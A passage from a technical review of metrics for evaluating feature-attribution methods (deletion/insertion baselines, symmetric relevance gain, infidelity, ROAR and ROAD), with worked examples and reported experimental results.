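where f_ℓ is the network up to its last layer, r holds the strengths, φ holds the positions, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The strengths stay fixed at their average over the dataset, so the image has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a typical photograph. Only the positions change during the search. Researchers normally use this technique, called feature visualisation, to find images that activate some part of a network strongly.

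If the search succeeds, the last layer receives only zeros, and the logits equal that layer's bias terms. In Picard and colleagues' measurements, this baseline removed information more efficiently than the existing ones and stayed closer to the training data.

The measurements favour this baseline to some extent by design. Information removal is measured from the logits, and the search pushes the activations that feed them towards zero. This also limits the strangeness score, because an image with zero activations is no further from the training data than it is from the training image with the smallest activations. An image could therefore do well on both measurements without looking like a photograph. Also, only the complete baseline image has zero activations. A deletion test pastes parts of it over a photograph, and because the network is nonlinear, replacing half of the photograph need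 not remove half of the evidence.

Picard and colleagues generated the baseline for nine networks and got very different images, depending on the architecture, the training data and how the developers had altered the training images. They accept that no single image carries zero information for every network. Deletion scores for two networks would therefore use different fills and be hard to compare. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the best possible image.

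Even with a perfect search, the results would still depend on the baseline. In the linear model of the previous section, the input goes straight into the last layer, so if we ignore the fixed wave strengths, the image with zero activations is the zero image. Gradient times input then gets the best deletion score, as it does with any zero baseline. The optimised baseline has a principled motivation, but it still affects which method ranks first, and Picard and colleagues did not test whether that method is the right one on a network whose reasoning they knew.

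### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues tried to change the score instead of the baseline. They built 40 versions of the test by combining their five fills with four patch counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000 per image) and two ResNet50s trained differently. They ranked six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs. The methods were LRP, saliency, integrated gradients, gradient times input, and versions of saliency and integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image.

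Across the 40 versions, deletion produced 17 different rankings. Removing the least important patches first, which gives the insertion score for the same fill, produced 23. Three of the methods illustrate the problem:

| Fill | Deletion ranking, best first | Insertion ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Regions from training photographs | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
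| Diffusion model | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Changing the fill moves integrated gradients from first place to last on deletion and from last to first on insertion.

Blücher and colleagues trace the disagreement to the score of a random order, R, which equals the R-OMS score. A good ranking gets a deletion score below R and an insertion score above it. Because the model's output is a probability, deletion can improve on a random order by at most R and insertion by at most 1 − R. If the fill preserves most of the evidence and R is 0.7, insertion has a range of only 0.3 for separating good methods from bad ones. If the fill destroys the evidence quickly and R is 0.2, deletion has a range of only 0.2.

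Their results fit this account. The gap between the methods' scores grew with R for deletion (correlation 0.88) and shrank with R for insertion (−0.92). The choice of fill also affected R much more than the number or shape of the patches or the choice of network did.

Their solution, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), adds the two improvements together:

SRG = (R − deletion) + (insertion − R) = insertion − deletion

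R cancels out, so a random order scores 0 on average and the theoretical maximum is 1 for every fill. Samek and colleagues had discussed a similar measure in an appendix, but later work did not adopt it.

With SRG, the 40 versions produced 7 rankings, which disagreed only about neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Scores also varied less across the versions. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for its improvement on deletion alone and 0.0128 for insertion alone. Blücher and colleagues conclude that SRG separates the test from the fill, so researchers could use a fill that takes little compute instead of a diffusion model.

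### The retest with ten baselines

Picard and colleagues repeated the SRG test on their ResNet50 with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods. The ranking still changed with the baseline, and they call SRG no more stable than deletion and insertion. That comparison is odd, because they had found insertion fairly stable on the same network. They blame the difference on Blücher and colleagues' fills, none of which, in their view, removes a lot of information.

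This explanation is doubtful. Both experiments used the dataset's mean colour, and Blücher and colleagues' regions from training photographs made the classifier's confidence fall steeply. The number of attribution methods is a more likely cause, since twelve methods form 66 pairs that can swap places, while six methods and a random order form 21. Picard and colleagues again show the result only as a chart of ranks, so readers can't tell whether the methods that swapped were nearly tied or far apart. Blücher and colleagues' count of distinct rankings has a similar weakness, but they do report where in the ranking the disagreements occurred.

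The linear model gives a more basic reason to expect SRG to depend on the baseline. For a given baseline, the same order is best for both insertion and deletion on a linear model, so it is also best for SRG, their difference. That order changes with the baseline. The table applies SRG to the three-feature example from the previous section, with weights (3, 2, 1) and values (0.2, 0.6, 1.0). The insertion and deletion sums both include the intact input and the fully replaced one, so a random order scores 0 on average.

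| Order of importance | Method that gives this order | SRG, baseline 0 | SRG, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Gradient | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Gradient times input | **1.2** | 2.2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Integrated gradients from 0.5 | 0.8 | **2.8** |

SRG removes the effect of R, which is the same for every method in a given test, but it cannot remove the baseline's effect on how much each feature matters.

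Blücher and colleagues report the same thing on a real network in their appendix. They calculated Shapley values for the standard ResNet50 with four different fills, then scored each set with SRG under the same four fills. When the test filled patches with the mean colour, the Shapley values calculated with that fill ranked first, and those calculated by extending the surrounding pixels ranked last. When the test extended the surrounding pixels, these two swapped places. The matching fill scored best in three of the four tests and fell only 0.0015 short of the best score in the fourth.

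They consider the result reassuring, because Shapley values with a mismatched fill still beat every other kind of method. With 25 patches per image and a test that extended the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching fill and 0.40 with the worst one, compared with 0.35 for LRP and 0.23 for integrated gradients. This test can therefore separate Shapley values from LRP whichever fill the Shapley values use. But the worst mismatch lowered the Shapley score by 0.07, more than the 0.05 between the worst Shapley values and LRP.

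The consistent rankings in the main experiment came from LRP and gradient methods. None of these methods fills in patches to compute its scores, so the experiment could not show the advantage a method gets when the metric uses the same fill.

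## Infidelity and the perturbation that fixes its best explanation

Deletion, insertion and SRG use only the order of an attribution's scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that uses the scores themselves. It treats an attribution as a set of predictions about how the output will change, and measures how wrong those predictions are:

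infidelity(φ) = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here f is the model, x is the input, and φ is the attribution, with one score per feature. I is a random perturbation that lists the amount subtracted from each feature, so the altered input is x − I. The drop in output that the attribution predicts is φ·I, the sum of each feature's score times the amount subtracted from it. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two drops, where E is the average over random draws of I. Lower is better, and an attribution that predicts every drop exactly scores 0.

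In the loan formula, each $10,000 of income adds 2 points. If the test subtracts $10,000 from the applicant's income, an income score of 2 correctly predicts a fall of 2 points, while a score of 8 wrongly predicts a fall of 8.

The formula does not specify the distribution of I. To replace some features with a baseline, the test subtracts from each of them the difference between its value and its baseline value, and leaves the other features unchanged. Yeh and colleagues also suggest a noisy baseline, a random choice among several baselines, and the removal of random square patches from images.

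### Infidelity as a regression

Finding the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares regression without an intercept. Each draw of I is one observation, the fall in output is the quantity to predict, the amounts subtracted are the explanatory variables, and the scores are the coefficients. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives

E[I Iᵀ] φ = E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

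and therefore

φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

Each entry of the matrix E[I Iᵀ] is the average product of the amounts subtracted from a pair of features. If the perturbations vary in every direction, the matrix has an inverse and there is exactly one best attribution. The model and the input are given, so the only free choice in the formula is the distribution of I, and that choice determines the best attribution before any attribution method runs.

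The same algebra gives the score of every other attribution:

infidelity(φ) = infidelity(φ*) + (φ − φ*)ᵀ E[I Iᵀ] (φ − φ*)

The first term is the part of the model's behaviour that no list of scores can predict, and it is the same for every method. The second is a squared distance between the method's scores and φ*. Infidelity therefore ranks attribution methods by how close their scores are to φ*.

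Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods are the φ* of some perturbation:

| Perturbation | Best attribution |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time changes by a vanishingly small amount | The gradient |
| One feature at a time becomes 0 | Occlusion score, divided by the feature's value |
| A random subset of features becomes 0, with Shapley weights | Shapley value, divided by the feature's value |
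| The whole input always becomes the same baseline | Any φ that predicts the total fall correctly |

The Shapley weights give a subset of k features out of d a probability proportional to (d − 1) / (C(d,k) × k × (d − k)), where C(d,k) is the number of subsets of that size. This favours very small and very large subsets. The formula divides by zero when k equals d, so in practice the scores are forced to add up to the total fall in the model's output.

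In the last row the perturbation never varies, so E[I Iᵀ] has no inverse and many attributions achieve the minimum infidelity. Removing pixels by setting them to zero causes the same problem for black pixels, because it leaves them unchanged.

### A feature that has reached its cap

Suppose the model is f(x) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.3x₂ and the input is (2, 1), so the output is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Raising the first feature above 1 has no effect on the output, as might happen with savings in a credit score.

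Under small noise, the first feature stays above its cap, so its changes don't affect the output, and the best attribution is the gradient, (0, 0.3). Replacing the first feature with 0 instead subtracts 2 from it and lowers the output by 1, so its best score is 1/2. Replacing the second feature with 0 subtracts 1 and lowers the output by 0.3, so its best score is 0.3. The best attribution is now (0.5, 0.3), which reverses the order of importance.

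Each attribution does badly on the test that favors the other. If the test replaces one of the two features with 0, choosing each half the time, the gradient has an infidelity of 0.5 and (0.5, 0.3) has an infidelity of 0. If it instead perturbs the features with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, the gradient's infidelity is essentially 0 and that of (0.5, 0.3) is 0.0025. Infidelities from the two tests are not comparable because their scale depends on the scale of the perturbations.

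The best explanation changes with the perturbation. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that with Gaussian noise the least-squares explanation is SmoothGrad, the gradient averaged over the same noise. In the example, SmoothGrad's score for the first feature is the probability that the noise pushes that feature below 1.

| Perturbation | Best attribution | More important feature |
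|---|---|---|
| Tiny noise | (0, 0.3) | Second |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | (0.16, 0.3) | Second |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 2 | (0.31, 0.3) | First |
| One feature at a time becomes 0 | (0.5, 0.3) | First |
| One feature at a time becomes 0.6 | (0.29, 0.3) | Second |
| Each feature shrinks by its own random fraction | (0.39, 0.09) | First |

Changing only the width of the noise or only the baseline can reverse the features' order of importance. The last row uses the perturbation from *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024), which multiplies each feature by a random number between 0 and 1. It lowers the second feature's score from 0.3 to 0.09, although that feature always contributes 0.3 per unit. Because every draw reduces both features, the regression shifts some of the error from the first feature's curved effect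 onto the second feature.

If the test always replaces the whole input with zeros, any attribution with 2φ₁ + φ₂ = 1.3 gets a perfect score. That includes (0.5, 0.3), but also (0, 1.3), which gives the second feature all the credit.

These answers are all correct about the model. The gradient shows whether slightly lower savings would have hurt the applicant, and replacement with zero shows whether having no savings would have. Infidelity measures how well an attribution predicts the change in the model's output under the chosen perturbation.

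### Scores per unit and scores per feature

On a linear model f(x) = w·x, the fall in output is w·I, so infidelity equals E[((φ − w)·I)²]. If E[I Iᵀ] is invertible, this is zero only when φ = w, the gradient. The baseline makes no difference here, unlike in deletion, but only because infidelity measures how well φ·I predicts the fall in output, which deletion does not measure.

The weight wᵢ is a score per unit, the change in output when feature i changes by one. Deletion to zero instead favours wᵢxᵢ, the feature's whole contribution. Infidelity multiplies each score by the amount subtracted from the feature, so the scores must be per unit. If a score already includes the feature's value, that value is counted twice.

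In the earlier example with w = (3, 2, 1) and x = (0.2, 0.6, 1.0), gradient times input gives (0.6, 1.2, 1.0). Suppose an infidelity test sets one randomly chosen feature to zero. The gradient then has an infidelity of 0 and gradient times input has an infidelity of 0.15, although the test removes features the same way deletion does.

Yeh and colleagues call scores per unit "local" and contributions "global", and recommend comparing them separately. For contributions, the test replaces the amounts in φ·I with a mask that is 1 for removed features and 0 for the others. In the example, gradient times input then has an infidelity of 0 and the gradient has 2.13. The result again depends on the baseline, because the correct contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ).

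Captum, a widely used library for attribution methods, leaves this choice to the user. According to its *Metrics* documentation, the multiply_by_inputs flag makes a helper function divide each perturbation by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the perturbation for a removed feature becomes 1. Users who set the flag wrongly get a score that reflects the mismatch in units.

A separate option, normalize, addresses the overall size of the scores. It multiplies every score by one number, β, before comparing predictions with outcomes:

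β = E[(φ·I)(f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[(φ·I)²]

This scale gives the attribution its lowest possible infidelity, so a method isn't penalised for reporting scores twice as large as they should be. A single scale can't convert contributions into scores per unit, because that requires a different factor for each feature. In the example above, it only lowers the infidelity of gradient times input from 0.15 to 0.12.

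The formula also allows β to be negative. On a linear model, an attribution of −w has every sign wrong, but β = −1 gives it a perfect score. Scaling by β is off by default in Captum, but Yeh and colleagues applied it to every attribution in their experiments, and Gevaert and colleagues included β in their definition.

### No explanation is best in every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues extend the regression view from the metric to the attribution methods. In their framework, a method fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the complex model over a neighbourhood, which is a distribution of altered copies of the input. Eight common methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in what the simple model has to match.

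| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradient |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Output |
| Integrated gradients | Input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradient |
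| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | Change in output |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to the original | Output |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Output |

They then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least d. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation is most wrong and take the points on the straight line to it as the new neighbourhood. The explanation belongs to the simple class, so its worst error over all inputs is at least d.

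For example, every straight line misses the capped feature min(x₁, 1) by at least 0.25 somewhere between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2. The gradient's line is exact from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 2 but off by 1 at x₁ = 0. The line for a score of 0.5 is exact at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2 but off by 0.5 at x₁ = 1.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood in the proof may contain only inputs of no practical interest. It is also trivial when the model is linear, since d is then zero. Han and colleagues provide more practical evidence with a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured the change in output, which should be small. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise,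 SmoothGrad and saliency did best.

The choice of perturbations in an evaluation affects how well each method scores. When a metric fixes one neighbourhood, as infidelity does once the perturbation I is chosen, a method's score partly measures how closely the method's own neighbourhood resembles the metric's. A poor score for Kernel SHAP under small noise therefore doesn't show that Kernel SHAP misdescribes the effect of removing features.

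Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the model when the model belongs to the simple class, so on a linear model it should return w. For continuous data, this favours saliency, SmoothGrad and C-LIME over methods that return wᵢxᵢ. Han and colleagues also show that setting a feature to zero can miss its effect entirely. For example, if a feature equals 1 and enters the model as sin(πx), its term is zero both before and after removal.

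Their principle favors scores per unit, which suit some questions better than others. On the loan formula, it recommends (2, −3, 1) for every applicant. These scores describe the formula perfectly but don't distinguish someone rejected for high debt from someone rejected for low income. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) has a similar limit. It proves that the gradient is the only attribution that satisfies its definition of quantitative faithfulness, but that definition concerns vanishingly small changes, for which the gradient is also the best attribution under infidelity.

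### The original experiments

Yeh and colleagues tested their metric on 50 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. For the results below, they compared contributions, removed random square patches and estimated infidelity from 1,000 draws.

| Attribution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
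| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not reported |
| φ* for square patches | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The last row has the lowest infidelity because it estimates, from 20,000 draws, the attribution that minimises infidelity. With Shapley-weighted perturbations, Kernel SHAP had the lowest infidelity, as follows from the algebra. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient calculation as it passes back through the network, is more worrying. It had lower infidelity than the gradient and integrated gradients on ImageNet, yet Han and colleagues list it among the methods known to produce attributions that don't depend on the model.

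A small human study gave more encouraging results. Each image showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and another on the caption. Sixteen people looked at attributions and guessed which half the classifier used. They were right 88% of the time with φ*, 53% with integrated gradients and 47% with the gradient (chance was 50%). Infidelity worked well here because the researchers already knew that the choice was between the two halves, and they used a perturbation that removed one half or the other.

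Their other main result concerns smoothing, which averages an attribution over nearby inputs as SmoothGrad does. They prove that

infidelity of the smoothed attribution ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity at nearby inputs

C₁ is small when the model's responses vary less between nearby inputs than the attribution's errors do. C₂ is at most 1 and is smaller when errors at nearby inputs cancel out. Smoothing helps if the fraction is below 1. The proof works for C₁ below 1/4, but the printed condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2, also allows C₁ = 1/4, where the denominator is zero, and larger values, where it is negative.

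In the experiments, smoothing nearly always lowered infidelity, but by very different amounts. In a separate test on MNIST with scores per unit and a noisy baseline, smoothing cut the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, while on ImageNet the improvement was 0.01 or less. Widening the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST first lowered infidelity and then raised it. This is probably because, under Gaussian noise, the regression's best attribution is the gradient averaged over noise of the same width as the test's, so averaging over a much narrower or wider range moves away from it.

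### Infidelity in recent work

Researchers still use infidelity with very different perturbations. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, uses 50 draws of Gaussian noise per image with a standard deviation of 0.02. Noise that small favours explanations close to the gradient. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses conditional distributions instead, replacing features with noisy versions of the values predicted from the remaining features. The number of draws also varies, and Captum defaults to 10. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) acknowledges that any perturbation distribution brings its own bias and treats its faithfulness scores as valid only under its own protocol. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also disagree with metrics that delete words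 from text.

A recent test suggests that infidelity fails in a more basic way. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether each of six metrics detected the damage. The test covered 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four families of models. Infidelity was among the metrics that failed, in its case on a permuted explanation. The paper also promotes its own metric, which rebuilds the model's predictions from the explanation and scores the result on unseen data.

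The algebra shows one way this can happen. In the three-feature linear example, gradient times input gives the correct contributions, (0.6, 1.2, 1.0). Under independent noise with variance σ², its infidelity is σ² times its squared distance from w = (3, 2, 1), which is 6.4σ². Shuffling the contributions into (1.2, 1.0, 0.6) lowers the infidelity to 4.4σ², because the shuffled list, though wrong as a set of contributions, is closer to w, the vector of scores per unit. This mismatch in units is only one possible cause of Selbæk and Hammer's result, and it would not affect a test that first converted every explanation to scores per unit.

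## ROAR: removing features and retraining the model

Deletion, insertion and infidelity all run the original model on altered inputs, so the output may fall because information was lost or because the inputs are unlike the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these causes by training a new model on the altered inputs, a test they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The new model's training images already contain the grey pixels that replace the removed ones, so they are normal inputs for it. If its accuracy is still lower than the original model's, the likely reason is that the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image could not replace.

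The ROAR paper's main evidence for retraining comes from an experiment that replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the mean colour. A ResNet50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. ResNet50s trained on altered photographs classified 63.53% of altered photographs correctly. Lost information therefore accounts for about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and the unfamiliarity of the altered images accounts for the rest.

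### The procedure

ROAR has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Use an attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
3. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, a fraction t of the total, with the mean value of their colour channel.
4. Train a new network of the same design from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
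5. Train five such networks for each t (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) and average their accuracy.

A better attribution method causes a larger drop in the retrained model's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on three image datasets: ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs), Food-101 (75,750 photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds). They also ran the reverse test, keep and retrain, which preserves the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the others, but it barely distinguished between methods.

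Testing 18 rankings required creating 540 altered datasets and training five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. Few researchers can train that many networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied ROAR to eight methods with three retrainings for each fraction, but only on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, because ImageNet would have required too many retrainings.

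### Popular methods that lose to random removal

Hooker and colleagues compared the attribution methods with two controls that don't depend on the network: a random ranking of the pixels and a Sobel filter, which marks edges using a fixed formula. The basic attribution methods were the gradient, integrated gradients from a black image, and guided backpropagation.

They also applied SmoothGrad to each basic method, with 15 noisy copies per image, along with two variants. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the copies' attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks after the test removed the top 90% of pixels:

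| Ranking | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel filter | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14% | 65.02% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 15.69% | 9.23% |

The last three rows combine plain gradients. All three basic methods did worse than random removal, and SmoothGrad did worse still, although it needs 15 times as many gradients as the plain gradient method. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where accuracy was 63.53% for random removal, 66.75% for the gradient and 10.41% for VarGrad. The basic methods' results include small exceptions at 10% removal, where guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on Birdsnap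 (58.47% against 60.11%), although Hooker and colleagues say these methods did worse than random at every fraction.

The sign of the scores explains a little of this. Squaring a single attribution, which ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores, moved the basic methods from slightly worse than random to slightly better. Signed rankings do better on deletion because they leave the pixels that count against the predicted class until last. But a newly trained network can also use those pixels as evidence, so ranking by absolute value does better under ROAR.

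Most of the gain from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad remained unexplained. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely scattered pixels.

### A new model that can use other features

The attributions describe the original network, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a fall in accuracy is still informative. If the original network had not used the removed pixels, everything it did use would still be there, and a new network should be able to do as well. When accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous, because the attribution may be wrong or the remaining pixels may contain the same information.

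Suppose a bank's records list each applicant's income in both dollars and euros, and the model uses only the dollar column. A faithful attribution gives all the credit for income to that column. When ROAR deletes the column and retrains the model, the new model learns to use the euro column, and accuracy stays the same. The faithful attribution therefore scores no better than one that picks an irrelevant column.

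Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data in which they knew the informative features. Each example has 16 features, generated from

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where the label depends on whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain z. The variable η is noise shared by all 16 features, and ε is a little extra noise for each one. They fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features had gone and the test began to remove the informative ones. They conclude that ROAR correctly exposes a bad ranking that the cheaper test rewards.

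The formula can also be read as showing that the original model relies on the 12 uninformative features. The best linear model for these data gives them non-zero weights, because it uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the four informative features. Removing them disrupts this subtraction, so the original model's failure is real. A retrained model can subtract the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly shows that the 12 features are not needed to predict the label, but it fails here as a test of faithfulness, because the model being tested used them.

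Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and addressed the problem of redundant features. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", for example, if the test replaces only "great" with a neutral placeholder, the retrained model can still recognise a positive review from "liked". Their Recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of words, trains a new model, recomputes the attributions from that model, and masks the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful attribution method should rank "liked" highly. On the artificial data above, with a linear model's weights as the attribution, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order and ordinary ROAR did worse.

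To summarise the results, they compute the area between two accuracy curves, one for random masking and one for the attribution method, and divide it by the largest area possible, in which accuracy drops at once to its level with every word masked. A score of 100% is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than random. They tested eight datasets and two kinds of model, an older recurrent network (LSTM) and the transformer RoBERTa. The recurrent network also has attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each word. Three of the datasets show how much the results varied:

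| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), LSTM | 29.8% | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB), RoBERTa | not tested | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), LSTM | 36.5% | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), RoBERTa | not tested | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Artificial stories (bAbI-3), LSTM | 77.7% | 73.0% | 53.9% | 25.9% |
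| Artificial stories (bAbI-3), RoBERTa | not tested | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

Integrated gradients ranked first on SNLI with one model and last with the other. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no single method can be recommended for all models and tasks. On a dataset of medical records about diabetes, only the recursive version of ROAR showed the gradient to be faithful, so redundancy affects the results on real text.

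The recursive version moves the test further from the original model, because it evaluates attributions computed for retrained models after the first 10% of words are removed. Madsen and colleagues accept that their metric evaluates a model architecture and not a particular model. It is therefore useful for choosing an attribution method for a type of model, but someone who wants to know why a particular model rejected an applicant needs a test of that model.

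### The mask reveals the class

A retrained network can also learn the class from which pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR greys out a patch on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can classify the images by the position of the grey patch, so accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score. They call this class information leakage.

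Their analysis uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the replaced pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that is available to the new network. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixel values give about the class once the mask is known, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The last is the information about the class that the mask would add given the altered image. If every replaced pixel has the same recognisable colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information about the class. If the fill hides the mask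 well, the last two terms nearly cancel.

Mutual information only loosely determines accuracy. For two equally common classes, Rong and colleagues' bounds allow any accuracy from 75% to about 89% when the image contains half a bit of information about the class. The mutual information account therefore explains how leakage can arise, but experiments are needed to measure how much occurs.

A ResNet18 trained on only the removal masks for CIFAR-10 images, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy when the masks came from a smoothed version of integrated gradients. A network trained on the full images reached about 85%. A second, small network identified almost perfectly which pixels in an altered image had been replaced with the mean colour, so a retrained classifier can evidently detect the mask.

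Leakage may also explain one of Hooker and colleagues' results on Food-101. Networks trained on only the top 10% of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad reached 83.30% accuracy, and those trained on only the bottom 10% reached 83.14%, compared with about 68% for a random 10%. The top and bottom of a ranking can't both contain the most informative pixels, but both can leave a pattern of grey that reveals the class. The sign of the scores may also contribute, because the bottom of a signed ranking contains the strongest evidence against the class.

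In text, missing words can leak the label. If an attribution marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, the test masks it there, and any review that still contains "bad" must be positive. Madsen and colleagues saw accuracy rise slightly on one dataset after the test had masked 60% of the words. They argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is but never more. This holds when the test removes the most important features first. Rong and colleagues show that when the test removes the least important features first, a meaningless map could get a perfect score if its ranking always led the test to remove pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other.

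### Noisy linear imputation and ROAD

Rong and colleagues' remedy is a fill that is hard to see. They assume that each removed pixel is roughly a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

removed pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on one another, so the method solves them together. The method, called noisy linear imputation, then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the exact averages. The researchers also tried a generative model, which hid the mask even better, but it sometimes invented features, such as patterns on a dog's coat, and worked badly when most of the image was missing.

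They tested the fill with eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. They ranked the methods at each removal fraction and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings from different tests. After retraining, the MoRF and LeRF rankings were unrelated with the mean colour (correlation −0.01), but the correlation rose to 0.61 with noisy linear imputation.

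The new fill also made retraining less important. With the mean colour, the MoRF rankings from the original network and from retrained networks had a correlation of only 0.15. With noisy linear imputation, the correlation was 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining from their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), which runs the original network on images filled with noisy linear imputation. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same hardware.

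The case for ROAD is weaker on larger photographs. Rong and colleagues repeated the experiment on Food-101, where the two removal orders agreed as follows:

| Test | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

On Food-101, ROAD's two removal orders produced unrelated rankings and agreed less than they did when removed pixels were filled with the mean colour. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and attribute it to accuracy curves so close together that small differences change the ranking. They also point out that perfect agreement between the orders may not be desirable, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. ROAD can still save compute on Food-101 by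 skipping retraining, because rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.81 in both orders.

### The fill still matters after retraining

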